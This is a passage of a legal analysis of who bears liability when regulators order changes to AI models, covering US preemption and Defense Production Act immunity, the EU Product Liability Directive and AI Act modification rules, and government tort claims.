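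Honda won by five votes to four. The majority found that the Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices so that it could compare them, keep costs down and avoid a public backlash. A state duty to fit airbags in every car would have defeated that plan. The four dissenters thought the Court was overriding state law based on a policy that was not clear enough in the standard itself.

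*Supreme Court Rejects Implied Preemption Defense Concerning Imposition of State Tort Liability* (Untereiner, 2011) contrasts this decision with *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a collision while sitting in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. The seat had only a lap belt, and her family claimed that it should also have had a shoulder belt. The federal standard let manufacturers fit either type. All eight justices who took part allowed the claim, because the government had left the choice open mainly for cost reasons and had no wider policy of keeping both types in use. The government also told the Court that the claim would not interfere with its aims.

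An AI regulator that accepts either a filter or retraining has probably given the developer a choice like the one in *Williamson*. It wants less dangerous advice and doesn't mind how the developer achieves it. The developer would have a defence like Honda's only if the regulator had a reason to want variety, such as the risk that a single filter used by every company could fail everywhere at once. The regulator would need to record that reason when it issued the order, because an explanation first offered after an injury will be much less convincing.

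### An order that leaves none

When federal law fixes the exact product or wording, a company can argue that it could not have obeyed both federal and state law. The clearest examples involve generic drugs, which must have the same active ingredients and labels as the brand-name originals.

In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a drug for stomach problems. They said that the label should have given a stronger warning. The Court ruled for the manufacturers by five votes to four, because a generic manufacturer could not change its label on its own. It would have had to ask the FDA to get the brand-name label changed first. A patient who had taken the brand-name version could still have sued under *Wyeth* for the same injury, because the brand-name company could change its own label.

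*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this rule to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller, and suffered a reaction that destroyed much of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her about $21 million. The manufacturer could not legally change the drug's ingredients or label, and the Court overturned the award by five votes to four. It rejected the argument that the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by taking the drug off the market, because under that reasoning almost no conflict between the two would count.

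That last point would help an AI developer, which can always switch a model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a binding federal order specified the filter word for word and barred any change, the child's family could not defeat the developer's defence just by arguing that it should have withdrawn the model. Jackson thought Monsanto could avoid liability by stopping sales, but she relied on a possible exception for cases where federal law already forbids selling a product with an inadequate label.

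Most orders that specify a change to a model would still leave the developer some freedom. An order might specify a filter but not the message users see when it blocks a request. If the filter blocked a question from parents whose child had been poisoned, the developer could still tell them to call a poison control centre. A claim that it should have done so would therefore not conflict with the order. Experts could rerun the system with that message added and check whether it still complied.

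These rules also apply only if the order comes from the federal government. An order from California's attorney general to add a filter cannot preempt a claim in Texas. Even in California, the developer would need a defence under state law. The developer might also be able to offer different versions in different states, which would weaken any argument that one state's order dictated the model's behaviour everywhere.

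### Airbags, a required safety device that killed some people

Airbags are the closest precedent for an ordered change that makes a product safer overall and still injures people. A 1991 US federal law required them for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the late 1990s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. But the agency also attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Many of the dead were children, and others were short adults who sat close to the wheel.

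The government's own test was part of the cause. It required manufacturers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at up to 30 miles per hour. An airbag has to inflate very fast to catch a body that size, and the force of that inflation can kill a small child. Manufacturers asked for a change, and in 1997 NHTSA allowed an alternative test that let them reduce the force. Nearly 90% of the deaths attributed to airbags were in vehicles made before 1998. In 2000 NHTSA adopted a new standard with tests for small women and children.

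The federal airbag mandate did not give manufacturers a general defence against injury claims. In *Collazo-Santiago v. Toyota* (1998), the First Circuit held that federal law did not block a driver's claim that an airbag was badly designed. The driver did not object to having an airbag, and the standard left most of the design to Toyota. Such claims could still fail on their merits. In *Pruitt v. General Motors* (1999), a California appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against a driver whose jaw was broken by an airbag in a low-speed crash.

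Claims about warnings were less likely to succeed where the government had written the text. NHTSA specified the wording of the airbag label on the sun visor and restricted what else manufacturers could put there. In *Fisher v. Ford* (2000), the Sixth Circuit rejected a claim that Ford should have given a fuller warning about the danger to short drivers. Manufacturers were therefore much better protected against claims about the label, which the government dictated, than against claims about the airbag, which it had only told them to install and test.

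The airbag comparison fits the filter fairly well. A regulator could set a test of dangerous requests that rewards excessive blocking, just as the crash test rewarded excessive force, and developers would still be responsible for how they passed it. The comparison is weaker for retraining, because an engineer can measure how hard an airbag strikes a child-sized dummy, but nobody can list in advance every subject on which retraining might damage a model's advice. A court may therefore find it harder to identify a safer design that the developer should have chosen.

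### Do any AI laws displace injury claims?

No AI statute in force in early December 2026 appears to displace injury claims against a model's developer. The White House framework of March 2026 was only a proposal, and the accord is voluntary, so neither creates a federal duty that a verdict could conflict with.

Older statutes can still protect the makers of some AI products. If a diagnostic tool counts as a medical device and has passed the FDA's full review, its maker can rely on *Riegel*. But most AI devices have reached the market through the quicker equivalence review, so they are closer to the pacemaker in *Lohr*. The maker of a chatbot that gives medical advice without any FDA review cannot rely on *Riegel* either.

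A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It still allows other defences, so a developer could dispute causation or blame an overseer's order. According to its preamble, the EU's AI Act does not affect people's existing rights to compensation.

### The immunity clause in the Defense Production Act

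The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could offer a developer unusually broad protection. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, nobody has to pay compensation or a penalty over conduct "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with the government's rules and orders under the Act. This protection applies even if a court later declares the order invalid.

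Courts have seldom applied the clause, and the best-known cases have little to do with bodily injury. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over the late delivery of passenger jets during the Vietnam War. The Fifth Circuit accepted that informal government pressure to put military work first could excuse the delays, as a formal order would, though the court also relied on the terms of the contract. In *Hercules*, the Agent Orange manufacturers argued that the clause entitled them to repayment of their settlement costs. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that it "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". A developer can therefore use the clause to defend against a claim, but not to recover the cost of a settlement from the government.

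Courts have also looked closely at whether the government gave an order at all. Families of workers who died of Covid-19 sued Tyson Foods over conditions at a meat plant in Iowa. Tyson said the federal government had directed it to keep the plant open, and cited a presidential order under the Act. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the Eighth Circuit held that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not directed it to. The ruling decided only whether the case belonged in federal court, but it suggests that official encouragement would not be enough to protect an AI developer, despite the *Eastern* decision.

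If the Pentagon formally ordered Anthropic to remove a refusal and the model then answered a request it would previously have refused, the resulting harm would fit the clause's wording well. The word "indirectly" also helps cover distant side effects, such as bad medical advice from a model retrained on military tasks. The clause protects compliance with invalid orders too, so Anthropic would not first have to prove that the Pentagon had the power to order retraining, which Rozenshtein doubts.

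A victim would have two good replies. One is that Congress was mainly thinking of companies that broke private contracts to serve the military first. A court might accept this because the clause is next to a ban on discriminating against priority orders, and its heading refers to "compliance with invalid regulations". The other is that the harm resulted from careless training, which the order did not require. A rerun test might support this. The text is broad enough that a developer could still win, but no court appears to have ruled on an order to change an AI model.

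A threat would probably not be enough to protect the developer. If Anthropic had given way in February 2026, it would have been signing a contract under pressure, not obeying an order. According to Rozenshtein, a company that received an order would most likely comply under protest, because disobedience can be a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend it. For liability purposes, this would also create a clear record that the company was obeying an order.

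The president's powers under the Act were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the U.S. Congress extended them to December 11 in a temporary spending law. President Trump signed it on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill would extend the powers by five years and make other changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

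The immunity clause is one of four sections of the Defense Production Act that do not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A developer that obeyed an earlier order should therefore keep its protection if Congress misses the December deadline. Agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the gap, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, so a developer that complied with a new demand might have no valid order to rely on.

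### The European defence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, so it covers AI models whether or not they are built into a physical device. The directive imposes strict liability for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but a business that only loses money cannot claim under it.

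A maker can escape liability by proving that the defect that caused the damage "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The previous directive, from 1985, referred to "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities". Under either wording, obeying the law protects the maker only if the legal requirement caused the defect. If a regulation set a refusal rate and the developer chose a filter that also blocked first aid, the defect would be due to the developer's choice. If the regulation prescribed that filter, the developer would have a good defence.

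It is less clear whether an order to a single company counts as a legal requirement. Suppose a national authority orders one developer to install a specific filter. The developer can argue that the new wording drops "regulations", a word that suggests general rules, and that a binding order is law for the company that receives it. Like a company bound by a general rule, the developer must either break the law or sell a defective product.

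The claimant could answer that the phrase concerns requirements for products, whereas the order was addressed to a company. The EU's Court of Justice also said in *Veedfald* (2001) that courts must interpret a producer's defences strictly. The developer still seems to have the better argument if the order was binding and specified the change, because the purpose of the defence applies fully to such an order. British law is clearer, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 protects compliance with a requirement "imposed by or under any enactment", which can naturally be read to include an order made under a statutory power. But that Act generally doesn't cover software supplied on its own.

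Following a testing institute's advice would not count as a defence under either US or European law. Obeying a US order would be a weak defence in Europe. If a US regulator required a filter and the developer also installed it in the European version, the developer would have to explain why it had not supplied Europeans with a different version. Obeying a European order that allowed several remedies would not be a defence either, because the developer would have chosen the remedy, as it would under a US order that specified only the result.

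An authority's intervention can also help the victim. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider any recall or other relevant safety intervention by an authority or a company. Under the directive's preamble, however, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. So if an authority orders a developer to fix a model's advice on medicines, someone injured by the old version can use the order as evidence but still has to prove the defect. The developer can reply that, under the directive, a later, better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

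Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. A developer that disobeys a binding order because it thinks the ordered filter is dangerous therefore takes a considerable risk, and may also be fined. The directive has separate rules for companies that modify a product and for cases with several liable parties.

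### Must a developer who obeys also warn, monitor and object?

Besides obeying a regulator's order, a developer must warn and monitor. The argument that it must also object is only partly right. These duties also differ in who can enforce them.

The duty to tell the authority about new dangers is well established in regulated industries. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Durnell* that pesticide manufacturers must keep reporting harmful effects after approval or face civil and criminal penalties. Kavanaugh cited that duty as part of his answer to the worry that an approved label might become outdated. In the EU, the AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

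Yet a victim often cannot sue a company for keeping information from a regulator. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected claims that a consultant had deceived the FDA to get bone screws approved, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. Some appeals courts allow a narrower claim when state law independently required the company to pass on a warning. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit let a patient claim that a manufacturer should have told the FDA about problems with its pain pump. Where courts do not allow such claims, a developer could break its duty to report and still keep its defence against the person it injured.

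Whether the developer should warn users depends on the order. If the order bans any added text, as the visor label rules did in part, a victim can hardly argue that the developer should have added a warning. If the order doesn't address warnings, the developer should tell users about any danger it knows of.

Monitoring matters most when the developer can still change the model. Wyeth was responsible for its label at all times because it could strengthen the warning as new evidence arrived. Most AI developers have much more control, since they can see failures in their own service and issue an update within days. Under the European directive, a maker generally can't avoid liability by saying that a defect arose after release if the cause was a missing safety update it could have supplied. A developer like Anthropic, which cannot access its model once the Pentagon has deployed it, has a better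 excuse for not noticing a fault.

A developer's duty to object depends on how much freedom it has. In *Mensing*, the FDA thought that generic manufacturers should have asked it for a stronger label. The Court held that the claims failed even if such a duty existed, because liability depended on what the manufacturers could do independently. The Missouri appeals court had similarly faulted Monsanto for not seeking a change through the EPA, according to FindLaw, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

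A company that can change its own warning faces a stricter test. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court required a brand-name drug manufacturer to show that it had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the agency had refused to approve that warning. An AI developer in that position would have to send the regulator its test results, explain that the filter blocks first-aid advice and ask for permission to loosen it. If the regulator refused in a binding decision, the developer would have a good argument that it could not lawfully have done more.

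Objecting to the order is also risky, because the objection proves that the developer foresaw the harm. But staying silent is riskier if the developer has already found the fault in its own tests. A court can order it to disclose the results, which would show that it knew about the danger and never gave the regulator a chance to correct the order.

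## When does the one who changes a model become its maker?

Under European law, someone who changes a model counts as its maker if the change is substantial, the original developer did not control it, and they then supply the changed model or put it to use. A regulator that only gives orders does not meet the last condition. An authority that retrains a model and runs it for the public may meet all three. American law rarely transfers the maker's role in this way, and the original maker's responsibility depends mostly on whether it should have expected the change.

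The European rule exists for a practical reason. A developer tests the version it sells, and those tests no longer apply once somebody else has retrained the model or removed a filter. Whoever made the change knows what it was and can better test the result.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before release, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

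According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a later change to a system is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one that needs a new assessment, but tests on aspects the change did not affect don't have to be repeated.

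Almost any change an overseer makes to a high-risk system could qualify as a substantial modification. Schnurr's list includes fine-tuning (further training on new examples), unlearning, new tools, reconfigured filters, and standing instructions that unlock new abilities. But in June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to distinguish a substantial modification from a routine update.

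It is also unclear how to treat a change that makes a system safer overall. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, the test is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The chemistry filter that also blocks first-aid advice prevents more injuries than it causes, but it arguably creates a new kind of hazard. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a more lenient test for general-purpose models. They would treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. The filter might still fail, because it reduces only one risk and increases another.

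A developer can influence in advance whether a later change counts as a substantial modification. If the developer plans for a stricter filter in its original assessment, installing that filter later is not a substantial modification, whoever asked for it. A planned change can still cause harm. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has tested the second system on the new kind of scores, so it may perform worse. A patient could die because of the update even though neither system had undergone a substantial modification.

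### What passes to the new provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, on shared responsibility, says an outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The third way requires no technical change, so a government customer could become a provider just by using a chatbot to choose between job applicants. Hacker and Holweg think that using ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates would be enough, even if staff check the results. Schnurr is less sure that using the chatbot only to summarise and compare CVs would be.

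Once the role passes, the first provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still give its successor technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An authority that ignores such a clause would therefore take on the provider's duties without a right to the first provider's help.

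None of this applies in practice yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### The one-third threshold

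Article 25 does not cover someone who retrains a general-purpose model without giving it a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill that gap. They treat an outsider as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of harm on a very large scale). The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

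Engineers measure that computing power in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. They commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens, would therefore have needed:

6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to retrain the model on more than eight trillion tokens. If an authority retrained the model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is nearly 2.8 million times higher, yet 6,000 examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. New filters and standing instructions require no retraining, so they don't count towards the threshold.

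Developers often keep the amount of compute they used for training secret. If the outsider neither knows this figure nor can estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For the model above, the fixed threshold would be a third of the one an authority would face if it knew the actual figure.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, and it concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today. An outsider that crosses it has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the outsider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. It adds that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of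 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Below the threshold, the original developer seems to remain the provider, though Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself does not address who must comply after someone else has modified a model.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add a second test, a structured review of what the change might lead to. An outsider would become the provider if either test indicated a major risk. Rewriting a model's instructions would usually not count as a substantial change, unless the new instructions called for something like hate speech or deception. Retraining a model to remove its refusals usually would, however little computing power it took. Their approach suits the changes overseers make much better than the threshold alone does. Its weakness is that a review covers only the consequences that somebody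 thinks of.

### Who must compensate the victim in Europe

Victims can claim compensation mainly under national negligence law and the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer under the Directive. Being a provider under the AI Act does not by itself make someone liable to pay compensation.

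The directive takes its definition of substantial modification from the relevant product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and created or increased a hazard. Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI the relevant rules are those of the AI Act, so that every new provider would also be a new manufacturer. Their argument should not extend to the one-third threshold, because it comes from the Commission's guidelines, which apply only to the AI Act. An authority that retrained a model on 6,000 bad examples could therefore become its manufacturer without becoming its provider, though no court has yet decided the point.

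A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that its change did not affect. If an authority replaced a filter and the defect was false information in the model itself, the defence should succeed. The defence is much harder to apply to retraining, because retraining leaves no part of the model clearly unaffected. Rerunning the incident on the old version is probably the best substitute for identifying an unaffected part. Hacker and Holweg suggest that developers deposit original versions in a voluntary repository for this purpose, and that the law create a new presumption against any developer that did not.

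The original manufacturer stays liable for a defect that arises after release if it comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update or a missing safety update. Under the directive, control includes changes the manufacturer makes itself and changes by others that it authorises or consents to. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which the right to compensation normally expires, so a model that somebody keeps modifying could expose its manufacturer to claims for much longer.

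### American law asks what the maker should have expected

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller is strictly liable for a defective product only if it reaches the user without substantial change. New York's highest court applied this condition closely in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine so that it could mould beads onto a cord, and a worker's hand went through the hole and was crushed. The court ruled for the machine's manufacturer, despite evidence that the manufacturer should have known the gate got in the factory's way. The judges did not think a manufacturer had to design safety features that nobody could defeat.

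Many other states hold the manufacturer liable if it should have foreseen the change and could reasonably have designed against it. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which the court said that failing to prevent a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. Even New York makes an exception for warnings. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for not warning people about using the grinder without its guard.

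The comparison with machines works fairly well for filters, which resemble the guards on a machine. A developer that gives a testing institute the means to switch off its classifiers, as the developers did for AISI, expects the institute to use them. It would struggle to call the change unforeseeable, and should warn the institute how the model may behave without the classifiers. The comparison is weaker for retraining. A developer can foresee that a customer will retrain its model but may not foresee that the retraining will damage some unrelated ability. Courts would have to decide how specifically the developer needed to foresee the problem.

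American law is less developed on the liability of whoever made the change. Strict liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and an overseer that alters a model usually does neither, so a victim would have to prove that the overseer was negligent.

A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would go further. Introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, it has not become law. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A deployer (someone who uses or operates the AI product) could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Because that provision is aimed at deployers, an auditor that altered a model but never operated it for its own purposes could argue that it falls outside the bill. The California law against blaming an AI system's autonomy only removes a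 defence, so it does not make modifiers liable either.

### A regulator dictates the instructions

Suppose a regulator writes the exact wording of a chatbot's new standing instructions, and the developer installs them. This is a specified change, not a direct edit, because the developer carries it out. The developer also keeps control of the model and supplies the changed version to the public.

On the wording of both EU laws, the developer therefore remains the provider and the manufacturer. This holds even if the regulator wrote the sentence that led to the injury, because the regulator has not supplied anything. The result would be the same in the United States, because the developer itself sells or operates the changed version and cannot point to an alteration by someone else.

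The developer could reply that a binding order left it with no real control. No court has ruled on this argument, but it looks weak because the directive's definition depends on who made or authorised the change and does not mention how freely they did so. The defence for products that comply with legal requirements fits this complaint much better.

Once the high-risk duties apply, a developer that receives such an order for a high-risk system may have to carry out a new assessment before releasing the version the regulator wants, if the original assessment did not foresee the new text. If the regulator sets a deadline of a few days, it could be impossible for the developer to both complete the assessment and meet the deadline.

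### An auditor retrains the model and hands it back

Suppose instead that an auditor finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice, retrains a copy on its own computers and returns it to the developer for release. The auditor had the weights when it made the change, and under the Commission's guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model.

The developer would very probably still be the provider. The guidelines apply the one-third threshold only to outsiders who are not acting on the original provider's behalf, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reads the threshold the same way. The guidelines also treat a company as the provider if it has a model developed for it and then puts that model on the market. The developer also remains the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, because it consented to the change and chose to release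 the result.

This is an inference from the texts, and it depends on the developer's genuine consent. If a regulator had appointed the auditor and ordered the developer to release whatever the auditor produced, the developer could plausibly say that it had authorised nothing. The auditor's position would also differ if it released the retrained model under its own name, because it would then be supplying a model itself.

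The auditor might still be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Under the directive, such a manufacturer can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and components can include software. Some retraining methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small separate module called an adapter. If a paid auditor supplied a faulty adapter, a victim could argue that the auditor had manufactured a component. The argument would be weaker if the auditor had changed the original weights directly, because there would be no separate item. An auditor that only tests or certifies a model does not supply a component.

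In the United States, the developer would again be selling the retrained version as its own product. Because the auditor changed the model before the sale, the developer could not rely on the rule about alterations made after sale. It could try to recover some of its losses from the auditor, but it could not defend itself against the victim's claim by arguing that the auditor was the maker.

### An authority runs its own altered copy

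The case for treating an overseer as the maker is strongest when an authority obtains a model's weights, retrains the model and runs the result itself. The authority then controls the change and puts the model into use, and the developer may not know what the authority changed.

The AI Act allows a public body to be a provider. Its definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, includes any "public authority, agency or other body", and a maker can put a system into service by using it itself. If a benefits office retrained a general-purpose model to decide who receives support, it would become the provider of a high-risk system once the duties for such systems apply. The Act would not cover a model that a defence ministry used only for military purposes.

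It is less certain that a public body can be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, because a product has to be supplied or put into service in the course of a commercial activity. The best precedent is *Veedfald*, which the Court of Justice decided under the old directive. A Danish public hospital had flushed a donated kidney with a defective fluid made in a hospital pharmacy, and the kidney became unusable. The Court held that the local authority running the hospital could still be liable even though public funds paid for the treatment and the patient paid nothing.

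By analogy, a public hospital that retrains a diagnostic model for its own patients could well be the manufacturer of the retrained model. This is much more doubtful for a police force or tax office, because it is exercising public power instead of providing a service that a private company might also offer. A court might find no commercial activity, and the victim would then need to claim under national law on the liability of public bodies.

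The developer's position depends on whether it consented to the change. If it only failed to forbid retraining, it should be able to say that the change was outside its control. If it reviewed and approved each retrained version, it probably could not say this, and it might remain the manufacturer of a model that someone else was running. This gives developers an incentive to hand over the weights and avoid reviewing later changes, which is unfortunate because a developer that stays involved is more likely to notice a dangerous side effect.

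A testing institute that alters a model only for an experiment is less likely to count as its maker, since it is not offering the model to anyone or using it for its intended purpose. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a European institute repeated AISI's hacking exercise, a victim could argue that it became a real-world test when the agents began contacting real people. The institute might then lose the exemption, but that alone would not make it a manufacturer.

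In the United States, the nearest example would be a military-tuned model that the Pentagon had retrained in-house. The developer would argue that the Pentagon had substantially changed its product, and the victim would reply that the developer had supplied the weights so that the Pentagon could change them. The developer's argument would be stronger if the version from before the retraining did not fail in a rerun of the incident. But strict product liability would fit the Pentagon poorly because it does not sell the model, and a negligence claim against it would first have to overcome the government's immunity.

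## Can the public authority be made to pay?

A victim can sometimes make a government pay for its regulator's mistake, but usually only if an official broke a fixed rule or made an ordinary blunder. Courts in the United States and Europe seldom award damages for poor decisions about what to order, how strict to be or how closely to check, which are most of the decisions an AI overseer makes.

### What the US government has agreed to

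Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave a general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. A victim can claim for an injury, death or loss of property that a federal employee negligently caused, if a private person who did the same thing would be liable under local law. The victim has to submit the claim to the agency first, and a judge hears any lawsuit without a jury. The Act doesn't allow strict liability, so even if an agency retrained a model itself, the victim would have to prove that the agency was careless.

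Of the Act's many exceptions, the discretionary function exception matters most for regulators. The court in *Boyle* later relied on it to protect contractors. It covers officials' policy judgements "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so proving that an official judged badly is not enough. Cass (1987), in a report for a federal advisory agency, observed that the text does little to clarify the exception's scope.

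The U.S. Supreme Court set out the two-step test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A judge first asks whether the official had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific course of action and the official ignored it, the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the judge asks whether it was one that public policy could inform, such as a trade-off between safety and cost.

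A victim can win at trial and still lose the case years later because of this exception. The exception limits the court's power to hear the case, so neither side can waive it. The Department of Justice's *Irving v. United States Opposition* describes an appeals court that considered the exception even though two of its earlier panels had rejected it and the government had not raised it again.

### Spot checks on aircraft

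Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) dealt with two accidents. In one, a fire broke out in July 1973 in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and the families said that the bin for used towels could not contain a fire, though safety rules required it to, and that the government should not have certified the design in 1958.

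The other aircraft was a small air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas in 1968, killing all four people on board. An engineering company had added a petrol-burning cabin heater, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the alteration. The trial court found that the heater's fuel line was defective and did not meet the FAA's own regulations. This case is the closer parallel for AI because the agency had approved a change to an existing product.

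Nothing indicated that an official had ever looked at the bin or the heater. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers, while a manufacturer might submit about 300,000 drawings for one new wide-body jet. The agency therefore left the full inspection to manufacturers and checked samples of their work. Burger held that the exception protected the decision to rely on spot checks and the inspectors' decisions about what to check. The FAA had a duty to "promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it".

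Rice (1985) complained that the ruling in *United States v. Varig* made the law on negligent inspection more confused, but the ruling has lasted. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), an appeals court again protected the FAA's certification of an aircraft.

*Varig* is a good comparison for AI testing because CAISI cannot test a model on every subject and must choose what to test. If it tests for hacking and misses a dangerous fault in the model's medical advice, *Varig* would probably defeat a claim that it should have tested that too. The ruling is less helpful to an agency that ran the medical test and misread the result, because the inspectors in *Varig* had not examined the faulty parts at all.

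### A vaccine licensed without the data

Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine, in May 1979. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. A federal health agency concluded that the vaccine had caused the disease. His family settled with the manufacturer and also sued the United States.

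They alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the manufacturer had to submit. They also alleged that officials had released the batch containing Kevan's dose knowing that it failed the safety standards, despite an agency policy of blocking such batches. The government replied that the exception covered everything a regulator did in running a regulatory programme.

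All nine justices rejected that argument. Officials had no discretion to issue a licence without the data, so the exception could not protect them if they had issued one. Nor could it protect their handling of the batch if the agency's policy left its staff no choice. The justices were deciding only whether the case could proceed, so they took the family's allegations as true.

Suppose an agency receives all the data and wrongly concludes that a product meets the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government's liability depends on whether applying the standard involves policy judgement or only objective science. If an AI rule requires a model to refuse 95% of a fixed set of requests, an official who miscounts the refusals has made no policy choice. If the rule requires an "acceptable" level of risk, nearly any conclusion involves a policy choice.

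*Berkovitz* is hard to use against the pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409. A victim would have to identify a required step that officials skipped. An internal policy can make a step mandatory, as the claim about the batch shows, but outsiders cannot identify such a step while the review framework is unpublished.

### The regulators who helped to run a bank

Thomas Gaubert was the chairman and largest shareholder of Independent American Savings Association, a savings bank in Texas. In 1984 federal regulators wanted it to merge with a failing competitor. Worried about Gaubert's other dealings, they asked him to withdraw from management and put up $25 million of property as security, and he agreed. In 1986 the regulators threatened to close the bank unless its directors resigned, and then recommended the replacements. The new chief executive had worked for the regulator.

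The officials became more and more involved in the business. They proposed a consultant, advised on when to put subsidiaries into bankruptcy, mediated disputes over salaries and reviewed the draft of a lawsuit. They never issued a formal order, but the bank followed their advice every time. The new directors soon announced that the bank owed far more than it owned. Gaubert claimed $100 million from the government for his shares and his property.

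The Fifth Circuit had let part of Gaubert's claim proceed. It accepted that the exception protected the policy decision to intervene, but thought the officials lost that protection once they took part in management. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) rejected that distinction. Running a bank from day to day also requires choices, and these officials made theirs to protect the deposit insurance fund and public confidence in savings banks. The exception therefore still applied, despite their constant presence and forceful recommendations. After the ruling, the Fifth Circuit's *Thomas M. Gaubert v. United States* (1991) upheld the dismissal of his whole case.

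The justices also made the test easier for the government to meet. When a rule or policy gives an official discretion, judges must presume that the official used it for policy reasons. They ask only whether the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis", not what the official was thinking. The exception still doesn't protect an official who negligently crashes a car on the way to the bank, because choices about steering have nothing to do with banking policy.

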